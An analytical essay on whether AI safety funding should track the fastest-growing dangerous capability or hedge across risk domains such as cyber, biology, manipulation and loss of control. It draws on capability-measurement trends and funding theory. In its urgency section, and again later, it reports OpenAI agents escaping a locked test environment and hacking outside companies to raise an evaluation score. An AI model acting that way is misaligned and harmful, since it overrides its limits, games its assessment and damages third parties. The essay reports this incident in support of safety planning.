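# Should AI safety funding follow the fastest-growing AI capability or hedge against a change in trend?

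## What is being allocated, and how capability growth is measured

AI safety work aims to prevent severe harm from AI systems, whether people misuse the systems or the systems escape human control. Money and specialists for this work are limited, and the AI capabilities that could do harm improve at different speeds. For example, a foundation with a fixed budget for the coming year might have to weigh two proposals, one on cyberattacks and one on the manipulation of people. AI systems complete noticeably longer cyberattack tasks every few months, while measured progress in manipulation looks flat. The foundation can put nearly all its money into the cyberattack proposal, or it can reserve some for the manipulation proposal in case progress there speeds up.

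These decisions allocate people's time as well as grant money. Researchers choose which problem to spend years on, AI companies assign staff to test their own models, and governments create specialist posts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, divides its staff among cyber, chemistry and biology, autonomy, loss of control, safeguards and societal impacts, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Many separate choices, made without a central authority, determine the overall allocation.

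Test-building competes for the same people. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do unaided, typically needs at least one to two weeks to put a single model through its software tasks, and it warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may skip some releases for lack of capacity. Creating new tasks takes even more work. To time two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks, an evaluator has to pay for 3,200 hours of expert work, with money that could have funded tests in another field.

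### Risk domains

A risk domain is an area in which AI could cause severe harm, and a dangerous capability is an AI ability that would make such harm easier. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes the four domains that matter most here. In cyberattacks, AI systems find weaknesses in software and write malicious code, and criminal and state-associated groups already use them. In biological weapons, the worry is that a model could give a novice the knowledge and laboratory instructions that only trained people used to have. Manipulation means using AI to change what people believe or do, though Google DeepMind (2026) tracks only systematic changes that could lead to severe harm. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

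Other lists differ a little. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* adds AI that does machine-learning research, because that could speed up everything else.

### Where capability comes from

A model's abilities have three main sources, and progress in one can stop while another carries on.

In pretraining, the first stage, developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, from which it gains broad knowledge. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, developers reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. This works most directly where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Pretraining and reinforcement learning are both training paradigms, meaning broad ways of producing capability. Scaffolding is software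 around the model that provides tools, memory, repeated attempts or helper models, and it leaves the model itself unchanged.

AISI's experiments show that the sources of capability growth can act separately. For persuasion, AISI found that extra training after pretraining added more than making a model larger did, and that small open models trained to persuade could rival bigger, more expensive ones. A funder who saw only increasingly large models without that training could badly underestimate what was possible. In cyber, AISI's staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one existing model, which raised its success rate on a set of development tasks by nearly ten percentage points without any new training.

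Reinforcement learning has made progress uneven. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify. It found no acceleration on a fourth measure, which used a setup that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on, although it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Models still lag on work that calls for judgement. In tests that METR published in November 2026, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

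Here, a stalled capability is one whose measured performance has stayed roughly flat over several model generations, and a revival is renewed fast improvement in a stalled capability. A trend reversal is either a revival or a slowdown in a fast-growing capability. The pattern in Epoch AI's data gives one reason to take revivals seriously. If judgement tasks lag because nobody has found a good way to reward judgement, a better reward method could end the lag without any sign in past scores.

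### Growth rates, doubling times and time horizons

Researchers often express a capability's growth rate as a doubling time, the number of months its measured value takes to double. A percentage score cannot keep doubling because it cannot exceed 100%, so they need a different kind of measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the most common one, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

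To estimate it, evaluators first time human experts on a large set of tasks. They then run the model on the same tasks and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) reports that β averages about 0.6 on METR's software tasks. With that value, a model has roughly a 35% chance on a task twice as long as its horizon. Its horizon at 80% success is about a fifth of its horizon at 50%, so two published figures are comparable only if they use the same success rate.

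A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks would take a person, and the model usually finishes them much faster. It does not mean that the model can do any two-hour job. Nearly all of METR's tasks are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR compares them to work for a new hire or freelancer who lacks background on the project. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

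Doubling times compound, and small differences between them soon become large. If a horizon doubles every D months, then after T months it has grown by a factor of 2^(T/D). AISI's estimates for cyber tasks serve as an example, since AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time of 8 months as estimated in November 2025 and 4.7 months as estimated in February 2026. Over 24 months:

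- with a doubling time of 8 months, the horizon doubles three times and grows by a factor of 2³ = 8;
- with a doubling time of 4.7 months, it doubles about 5.1 times and grows by a factor of about 34.

If a model is reliable on 16-minute tasks at the start, its successors would be reliable on tasks of about two hours in the first case and about nine hours in the second. For software more broadly, AISI used METR's results to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, task length would grow by a factor of roughly 50 over two years.

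These factors come with two cautions. First, the doubling time depends on the period an analyst fits. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found that offensive cyber capability had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 but every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Second, equal multiples can differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises from 2-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

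### Level, growth, distance to danger, and harm

"AI is advancing fastest in cyber" describes growth, but funders can easily read it as a claim about danger. Inferring danger from growth requires separate estimates of several quantities.

The level of a capability is how good AI systems are at it now. Capabilities at very different levels can grow at similar rates. In its 2025 comparison of domains, METR found that time horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks, yet were growing at similar rates. Self-driving improved far more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. Growth can also be known more precisely than level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's figures to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. The doubling time moved by less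 than 10% in every version, while a plausible systematic error in the human times shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at 4.7 months per doubling, it moves the date on which a horizon reaches a given length by less than six months.

Distance to threshold is the gap between a capability's current level and the level at which it becomes dangerous. Suppose capability A doubles every 4 months and must grow 64-fold to become dangerous, which takes six doublings, or 24 months. Capability B doubles only once a year but needs to double only once more, so it reaches its threshold in 12 months. A funder who ranked the two by growth rate would prepare for A first, even though B would become dangerous a year earlier.

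Real cases resemble both. AISI tests whether models can perform simplified versions of the steps needed to copy themselves onto other computers, an ability that matters for loss of control. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Few measures have risen faster, but AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete many steps in a row without detection.

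A score can also be flat when a model is not far from a dangerous level, as Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows. Google sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without extra safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and lower "alert thresholds" that give early warning. On a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, Gemini 3 Pro showed no statistically significant change from earlier models, though it did improve on another biology benchmark. But Google had at first been unable to rule out that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though further analysis found that it had not. In the same report, manipulation was flat and below its alert threshold, while cyber had met its alert threshold but not the critical level. A funder could not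 have told from the flat scores alone whether virology or manipulation deserved more attention.

Harm is the damage that would follow if the capability were in use. It depends not only on the model but also on whether attackers have the materials and skill they need and whether defenders are ready. Bengio and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much material barriers still hold back people who want biological weapons. On persuasion, AISI found that models were getting better at shifting political attitudes in conversation. But it also found that people who researched political issues with a chatbot changed their beliefs in true and false claims by almost exactly the same amount as people who used ordinary internet search. AISI notes that other studies have found larger effects. The worst case also matters, so a domain in which one successful attack could kill very many people may deserve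 money even if its threshold is far away.

### The two positions

One position is that the next grant or researcher should go to the domain where a dangerous capability is growing fastest, because defences there fall behind soonest. On this view, if another domain becomes the fastest-growing, funding should move there.

The other position is that funders should keep a small team working in every risk domain, with its own tests and contacts, even where the capability is not currently urgent. A new training method, new data or better scaffolding could revive a stalled capability before anyone could rebuild the expertise.

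Hardly anyone takes either view to its extreme, partly because work on any one problem has diminishing returns. The hundredth cyber researcher probably adds less than the fifth. So even a funder who trusts the trends completely has some reason to spread money across several problems, and the disagreement is about how much to hold back from the fastest-growing capability and what to use it for.

Much of the funding decision depends on how reliable the trends are. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest software time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, after a new model was estimated at about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the software forecasts were much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.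 An experienced forecaster with good data changed course sharply within weeks because of this uncertain measurement. A funder who reallocates with every new data point will make similarly sharp changes that affect people's jobs.

The sides also differ on how often stalled capabilities start improving again. The more often this happens, the stronger the case for funding standing capacity. In 2025, METR had data on too few domains with short time horizons to say whether those domains would catch up or stagnate.

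A funder can wait for the first visible sign of a revival if warning time is longer than lead time. Lead time runs from the decision to fund work in a domain until usable expertise and defences exist there. Warning time runs from the first visible sign of a revival until the capability becomes dangerous. Suppose a revival becomes visible when a capability is still three doublings, or a factor of eight, short of its threshold. At 8 months per doubling, the warning time is 24 months, and a team that takes 18 months to build is ready six months early. At 4.7 months per doubling, the warning time is about 14 months, and the same team is ready about four months late.

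## The case for following the fastest-growing capability

### Urgency

The simplest reason to put the next grant toward safety work on the fastest-growing capability is that this capability will probably reach a dangerous level first. Defences that arrive later cannot undo attacks that have already happened.

Delay also does more harm when a capability is growing fast. If a funder waited six months before starting work, the cyber tasks models can handle would become about 2.4 times as long, at AISI's February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months per doubling. At the pace METR found for self-driving, 20 months per doubling, tasks would become only about 1.2 times as long.

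People make this argument most often about cyberattacks. In May 2026 AISI wrote that "the time to invest in strong security baselines is now", after two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had beaten both of its earlier growth estimates. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in AISI's main cyber suite on every attempt, so the suite could no longer measure its limits. A month later, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) wrote in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) that they expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and that "The timeline is not years, it is months." On similar grounds, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats keeping evaluation and defence ahead of offence as the central challenge in cyber misuse, and calls for harder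 tests and faster patching.

Rapid growth in a capability does not prove that it is causing harm. AISI concedes that its results do not show how models would perform against defended, real-world systems. Its simulated attacks target small, undefended networks that the model can already access at the start. But harm outside the laboratory has begun. In July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to harden itself.

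Even so, urgency is a reason to prioritise whichever capability will become dangerous soonest, which may not be the one growing fastest. Cyber capability happens to be both high and growing fast.

A fast trend might also slow down, leaving the funder with defences against a threat that never came. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that today's exponential curves may flatten, though it describes this as unlikely, and argues that current models already create plenty of work. In the first weeks of a project to secure important software, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) adds that rapid advances in AI have often followed periods of apparent stagnation, so defenders should not count on a plateau. That is a good reason to keep preparing in cyber, but it is an equally good reason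 to prepare for capabilities that look stalled today, so it also supports hedging.

### Automated AI research

Some of the strongest calls to respond to rapid progress concern AI systems that do AI research, since progress there could speed up every other capability. METR's *AI Action Plan comment* of March 2025 told the US government that AI systems were improving at AI research "in a feedback loop that could be very destabilizing", and recommended standards for measuring this ability alongside cyber and weapons capabilities. An older recruitment notice, *METR is hiring ML research engineers and scientists*, says the risk from systems that can substantially improve themselves is hard to bound because new dangerous capabilities might appear faster than anyone could respond.

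By 2026, people inside the AI laboratories were making similar arguments. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported on a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", whose signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. One reason they gave, according to the text reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, was that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

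Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics with more focus, but does not prioritise this because of the urgency it feels about recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI) and automated alignment research. He also saw a "narrow window" for using the best models to secure critical systems. But OpenAI's motives are mixed. Pachocki says the company directs its research towards self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, so OpenAI is helping to create the urgency it responds to. A charity could accept all his claims about the pace of AI progress and spend its money on outside monitoring.

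IFP, a US think tank, examined the signatories' case in August 2026. It found empirical evidence of rapid progress towards automation, but said much less was understood about how far automation would accelerate AI or what harm would follow. It still recommended acting, preferring measures that would have some benefit even if the risk proved low. These included a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, and investment in biosecurity. IFP's recommendations therefore extended beyond AI research, although the pace of that research had prompted the report.

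### Nearsightedness

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a more general reason to concentrate on threats that are already in view. He argues that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to make out its form, its likelihood and the best ways to act on it. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. It might turn out that AI was not the most important risk, that this part of AI was not the critical part, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy work mattered more. In any of these cases, starting early would have wasted some of the work. Later researchers would also have better tools. Ord thinks it quite plausible that specific research done now could have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

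Ord compared present work with future work, but his argument also applies to a choice between domains. A team preparing for a revival in AI manipulation has to guess which training method will cause it and what kind of product it will appear in. A cyber team can study attacks that models perform today. On this reasoning, the funder should pay for the cyber work now and return to manipulation when it is clearer what form the revival will take. That only works if the warning before a revival would be longer than a new team's lead time.

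Ord's own conclusion is also different from "follow the fastest grower". The essay identifies four kinds of work that are worth more when done early:

- Course setting means finding out whether effort is going in the wrong direction. A correction brings more benefit the sooner it comes.
- Self-improvement covers training, political influence and better organisation, where the gain lasts and needs little upkeep.
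- Growth means using labour to produce more labour. An early hour of movement-building could, in Ord's estimate, yield a hundred hours later.
- Serial depth is a property of research that has to proceed in stages, as a builder has to finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. Ord is least certain of this one, and notes that business examples suggest lead times of a couple of years at most.

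Ord therefore recommends building flexible resources first, such as money, advocates and influence, and leaving most specialist research until later. Work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much as ordinary labour. A funder who moves all its specialists into cyber because cyber is growing fastest is doing nearly the opposite of what Ord recommends.

The best reply is that expected timelines have shortened. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, which was then more than 25 years away. Many people now think in terms of a few years, and Ord himself says direct work becomes more valuable as the threat approaches. Flexibility still matters, perhaps most of all to someone who plans to follow growth rates, because that plan needs people who can move from cyber to biology when the ranking changes. A field made up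 entirely of narrow specialists would have few of them.

Funders who prepare early for a specific threat sometimes predict it correctly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has put more than $10 million into AI security research and evaluations, and says in *The AI security landscape* (2026) that it did this work in anticipation of today's capabilities. But cyber capability was already rising in those years, so this is better evidence for extrapolating a visible trend than for preparing for a threat when no trend is visible.

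### Google DeepMind's rule for deferring risks

Google DeepMind has turned a related idea into a working rule. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the company's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence. It uses the example of a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

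For most risks, Shah and colleagues favour "observe and mitigate", which means releasing a technology in stages, watching for problems and fixing them. Rules that come too early can do more harm than good. Severe harms are different because society cannot wait to learn from the first incident. But precautions against them have to rest on limited evidence, so researchers may spend years on measures that prove infeasible, disproportionate or unnecessary. Shah and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", a term they take from Bengio and colleagues.

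Their approach is to sort risks by whether they are plausible given capability improvements that researchers can already foresee. The developer works on those risks now and defers the rest until there is more evidence, which may show that the worry was unfounded or suggest a better solution. For misuse risks it does not defer, the developer sets a capability threshold, ties it to a test score, forecasts when models will reach that score, and prepares the mitigation to match. For example, it might improve its detection of misuse as models get better at cyberattacks.

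The paper defers several things:

- Goal drift, in which a model's aims change as it reasons and forms new concepts after training. Shah and colleagues judged that models were still far too weak at this kind of learning, partly because of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that in early 2025 were easy for people and hard for AI. They asked researchers to keep watching for a change.
- AI systems that edit their own weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. The authors expect automated research to resemble human research for the foreseeable future.
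- The question of what to do if automation eventually speeds up capabilities research much more than safety research.
- Superintelligence, because nobody yet knows which capabilities it would have.

The paper also leaves out accidents, because ordinary engineering practice should handle most of them. It excludes harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems because addressing them often requires new institutions.

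Deferring a risk is safe only if there is some warning before it arrives. Shah and colleagues therefore rely on an assumption they call approximate continuity, that general AI capabilities rise fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, without large jumps. They can tolerate surprises that are not too large, frequent or general. They cite evidence that scores on broad benchmarks are predictable to within 20 percentage points when computing power grows tenfold. On individual tasks, they found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90% in one step.

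The evidence for continuity is fairly good, but the assumption concerns progress relative to inputs, while funders have to plan in months. If AI systems begin to supply much of the research effort, progress could be smooth relative to effort and still very abrupt in calendar time. Shah and colleagues accept this, but argue that automation will probably speed up safety research at a roughly similar rate, since safety and capabilities research share tasks such as running experiments. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) is less optimistic, arguing that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, and that human institutions may not speed up at all.

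The tolerance for narrow surprises is also a weak point. Shah and colleagues reason that if one capability suddenly improves, others will probably still keep a model from doing real damage. That is reasonable for a model with many weaknesses, but if a model is already good at everything else an attack requires, the stalled capability may be the only obstacle left, and a narrow jump would remove it. They also warn that most studies of jumps keep the scaffolding fixed. A new technique discovered outside the laboratory could suddenly give many users untested abilities. They say many of their plans would no longer be appropriate if a different training paradigm replaced the current one.

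The paper's rule is about foreseeability, which is different from growth rate. A steady trend makes a capability easier to foresee, but researchers can also foresee danger from a flat capability that is already near its threshold, and a fast-growing capability may have no clear route to severe harm. The paper does not rank domains by growth and aims for methods that work across many capabilities. It also recommends some slower research bets outside a developer's main programme, such as formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check systems.

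### Feedback from working systems

Where a capability exists, researchers can find out whether their defences work. In Anthropic's vulnerability project, once Mythos Preview was finding flaws by the thousand, the bottleneck in cyber defence moved from finding them to patching them fast enough. Defenders might have guessed this in advance, but now they know where more staff would help. Pachocki makes the same point about alignment, saying that concrete progress on it has generally been intertwined with progress in AI as a whole. For example, researchers can monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent only because reasoning models exist.

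*GPT-5 at CTFs* (2025) reports that AI systems went from mastering junior professional benchmarks to competing with elite international teams in "capture the flag" events (CTFs), which are hacking competitions. It advises governments to spend on permanent teams that test frontier systems directly. Building their own models would cost billions, and their own cyber tools would duplicate what companies already sell.

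An opponent can answer that by the time a dangerous capability is available to study, it may be too late to learn from it. This is less of a problem if testers get the model before anyone else. Shah and colleagues want internal attackers to try to break a model's safeguards, with advantages outsiders would lack, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work. But testing a capable model is also dangerous, as the OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face got out during a test.

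Researchers can also get some feedback in stalled domains. The Singapore Consensus recommends retraining openly released models to be harmful to see what they could do. A team studying manipulation could use that method to build a more persuasive model than any on the market and test defences against it. The results would cover only the training methods the team had thought of, which is a real limit when the concern is a new method.

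### Minimum size and crowding

A field may also need to reach a certain size before it achieves anything. A researcher working alone has nobody to check results or help build tests, and a half-finished method for controlling AI systems may prevent no harm. Suppose a funder can pay 24 specialists, there are six domains, and a team of fewer than eight produces nothing useful. The funder could form working teams in three domains, but spreading the specialists evenly across all six would leave four in each, too few to be useful.

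Comparisons with financial portfolios do not refute this argument. Investors diversify partly because they accept a lower expected return in exchange for less variation. A funder who wants to prevent a catastrophe cares about the expected reduction in risk, which spreading money does not automatically increase. Spreading money helps if extra effort in the leading domain has diminishing returns, or if small projects elsewhere produce findings that change later decisions.

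In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving describes a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and says it wants to "bet big from the start" where it has high conviction. It also says that money today is worth more than money in two years because organisations need time to expand and hire. This suggests that a major funder values scale, though the foundation does not claim that a smaller grant would have achieved nothing.

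An argument for concentrating funding does not establish where to concentrate it. *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* warns against treating AI as a single issue. In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter replied that aligning superintelligent AI comes first because the other problems mostly assume that humans remain in control. That is a coherent reason to put all funding into one problem, but it has nothing to do with growth rates.

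A field's need for a minimum size can even count against funding the fastest-growing domain. The minimum applies to the whole field, including work that others fund, and fast growth attracts other funders. Founders Pledge (2026), which advises donors, observes that governments and philanthropists are already moving quickly, and points to a June 2026 executive order that directs the US government to evaluate frontier models for cyber capabilities before release. Companies also buy security to protect themselves. If cyber has already passed its minimum, an extra team may achieve more in a neglected field that is just short of its own.

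Supporters of cyber funding can reply that a crowded domain still has neglected parts. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* (2026) asks Congress for money to help open-source developers, small businesses and local utilities, which it considers particularly vulnerable. Large companies' security budgets may not reach them. This is a sound reason to fund specific gaps in cyber, but funders have to look for those gaps because a doubling time won't show where they are. OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* (2026) applies a test close to the growth-following view, "large, near-term risks and immediate impact", and arrives at four areas: biology, cyber, model safety and the effects of AI on young people.

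## The case for spreading effort across risk domains

For a funder who wants to prevent as much expected harm as possible, the case for spreading effort across risk domains has to rest on facts about the work itself, not on an investor's aversion to risk. Work in a single domain may have diminishing returns, and nobody knows which capability trends will hold. A funder can also learn from small efforts where larger ones would help, and building expertise takes longer than moving money.

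### Why a risk-neutral funder would diversify

Several writers on charity start from the case against diversifying. *Should we give to more than one charity?* (Snowden 2019) argues that donors should not be risk-averse when their choices affect other people's welfare, so in simple cases they should give to a single charity. Tomasik (2013) reaches the same conclusion about large charities, because splitting a donation lowers its expected value unless the recipients do exactly equal good per dollar. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* adds that philanthropy has no equivalent of going bankrupt.

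A funder who minimises the probability of an AI catastrophe has already accounted for the fact that nobody could try again afterwards. So although such a catastrophe might look like that missing equivalent, it gives the funder no reason for extra caution.

Uncertainty about which domain matters does not by itself justify spreading funding. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 60% chance that cyberattacks will turn out to be the serious problem and a 40% chance that manipulation will. Suppose also that each dollar spent on the right problem does equal good, and each dollar spent on the other does none. An even split is certain to get half the possible benefit. Spending everything on cyberattacks has a 60% chance of getting all of it, so it gets 60% on average.

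Diminishing returns change the answer. Karnofsky (2016), in *Worldview Diversification (2016)*, explained why Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, divided its money among "worldviews", meaning sets of debatable beliefs that favour different kinds of giving, such as global health or animal welfare. He guessed that once a cause was receiving tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. He then imagined ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others. If one share of the budget does one unit of good in an ordinary worldview, then:

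- ten shares in the best worldview do 2 × 5 = 10 units of good;
- one share in each of the ten does 5 + 9 = 14 units.

On these figures, putting everything into the best option beats an even split only if that option is more than nine times as good as each of the others. With four risk domains and a returns curve of the same shape, four times the money does about 1.5 times the good, so the best domain would have to be more than about six times as good as each of the others. Some uneven split would do better than either an even split or funding only the best domain. Karnofsky accepts that the argument for spreading effort fails if one option is better by orders of magnitude.

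These numbers are intuitions, and other people's differ. Tomasik guessed that $1 billion would be worth 300 to 500 times as much as $1 million, whereas three tenfold increases at Karnofsky's rate would make it worth only eight times as much. The two guesses are compatible because Tomasik was imagining a donor who could spread the billion over hundreds of charities, while Karnofsky was thinking of money put into one cause. Returns can fall quickly within one field even if they fall slowly across many. The point at which they fall also moves as a field grows. Coefficient Giving, for example, has since made a single AI safety grant of $160 million.

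Once returns diminish, uncertainty also matters. Karnofsky extends his example by supposing that some estimates are wrong, so that an unknown one of the ten options is really worth 1,000 units per share and another is worth nothing. A funder who puts everything into the apparent best option has a one in ten chance of having picked the exceptional one, and can expect about 208 units. A funder who puts one share into each option is certain to have a share in the exceptional one, and can expect about 1,011. Risk domains are unlikely to differ this much, but the example shows why a modest presence in several fields can be worth more than a dominant presence in one, if the first share does far more than the tenth.

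Part of the case for diversifying across worldviews does not apply to risk domains. Coefficient Giving considers the most compelling argument for worldview diversification to be that people's values may have no common scale for comparing, say, animal suffering with human deaths. An AI safety funder can mostly compare engineered pandemics with cyberattacks on one scale, such as expected deaths. Disagreements about which risk domain matters more are largely about facts, so the funder has less excuse for not ranking the domains.

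Cheap work can at least narrow factual disagreements. Tomasik compares this to the "explore versus exploit" problem, in which a good algorithm sometimes tries an option that looks inferior in case it is better than expected. Nelson (1959) modelled a similar choice for the US Air Force in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*. He found that parallel projects make most sense when the advance sought is large, when it is unclear which alternative is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Funding a few people to test each new model for manipulation would meet the last condition, since it would cost little compared with a full programme of defences.

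But the Air Force needed only one of its competing projects to succeed, and it could cancel the others. Proving that AI cyberattacks are dangerous does little to show whether AI manipulation is, so each small team has to learn something about its own domain. If a team produces no measurements that could change the next budget, funding it can't be justified as a way to learn.

Karnofsky also sees option value in staff capacity. He expected Open Philanthropy's views to change over ten years, and thought it would then be glad to have people in place who could expand the work quickly. This reason supports funding stalled domains more specifically than the others do. Diminishing returns in cyber, for example, could equally justify moving money within cyber defence. Only the possibility of a revival, combined with a long lead time, justifies paying for a manipulation team when manipulation looks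 flat. How much spending this justifies depends on the lead time, which differs by domain.

Spreading effort across risk domains does not require every donor to diversify. Coefficient Giving thinks smaller donors can sensibly focus on one area. But if they all choose the same area, their combined gifts may be large enough to run into diminishing returns, as *Philanthropic diversification*, a reference entry for donors, points out. A small foundation can therefore put its whole budget into persuasion research, for example, if it has checked that larger funders are covering cyber and biology.

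### Portfolios for other kinds of uncertainty

People in AI safety have argued for portfolios for years, but usually because of uncertainty about something other than risk domains. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argued for a portfolio of research approaches. Because nobody knew what advanced AI systems would look like, she wanted different teams to work under different assumptions about their design. Teams that expected future systems to resemble current ones would run experiments on current ones, while the others would do more theory or look for alternative designs that might be safer.

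Krakovna judged a line of research partly by whether it covered a reasonable assumption that others had neglected. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did controversial theoretical work, but she thought it useful because no other group shared its combination of assumptions. The neglected possibilities she listed included less popular learning algorithms and AI systems built from many separately trained parts. She also suggested that grantmakers might filter proposals for quality and then choose by lottery among those that passed, to widen the range further.

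Later events support her approach, but they also show that a portfolio covers only the possibilities somebody has thought of. Researchers had by then used one of the methods she mentioned, learning goals from human feedback, to teach a simulated agent to do a backflip, and it later became a standard way to train chatbots. But her list of neglected assumptions did not include the possibility that the leading systems would be language models trained on huge amounts of text.

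Her argument applies differently to risk domains because, unlike many research approaches, they are not substitutes for one another. If one research method makes AI systems safe, the world may not need the others, but good cyber defences do not stop a pathogen.

Even if safety is needed in every domain, a funder should put each dollar where it removes the most risk, which may mean funding domains unequally. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% from cyber and 5% from biology, and the two are independent. The chance of avoiding both is 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%. Cutting the cyber risk by one percentage point raises that to 76.95%, and cutting the biology risk by one point raises it to 76.8%, so the same reduction helps slightly more where the risk is larger. The need for safety in every domain supports spreading funding only if the first dollars in a neglected domain remove more risk than further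 dollars in a crowded one.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Toby Ord asks how to plan for transformative AI when its arrival date is uncertain. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He argues that planners should neither plan around the year they find most likely nor wait for the uncertainty to clear, since it probably won't clear until the events are under way.

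Ord wants the whole community's portfolio to cover both early and late arrival. He thinks governments, civil society and academics do too little to prepare for early arrival. People who already work on AI risk may instead be neglecting work that takes five or more years to pay off, such as founding a research field or training students. His example is AI governance, which Allan Dafoe was trying to found as a field ten years earlier and which now has hundreds of practitioners.

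Ord uses a simple calculation to show why slow work can still be worthwhile when transformative AI may arrive soon. A book takes about five years to have a real impact, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the expected value it would have with no risk of being too late. If the chance were one in two, it would keep only half.

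A funder could apply the same discount to a five-year effort to build up research on AI manipulation, but would also have to account for the chance that a stalled capability never revives. Ord's book will probably matter eventually if it is out in time, since Ord expects transformative AI to come at some point. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a revival in the next ten years, and that one revival in three would come before the new field was ready. There is then only a 20% chance that a revival comes in that period and the field is ready for it. That might still justify the cost if the field is cheap or the possible harm is very large, but the discount is much heavier than the one on Ord's book.

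Progress may also revive in several domains at once. If AI systems took over much of AI research, capabilities in persuasion, biology and cyber could all speed up within months of each other. A funder might have planned to respond by moving specialists from one domain to another, but every domain would need them at the same time. This is a good argument for keeping specialists in each domain permanently, even though moving them around would be cheaper.

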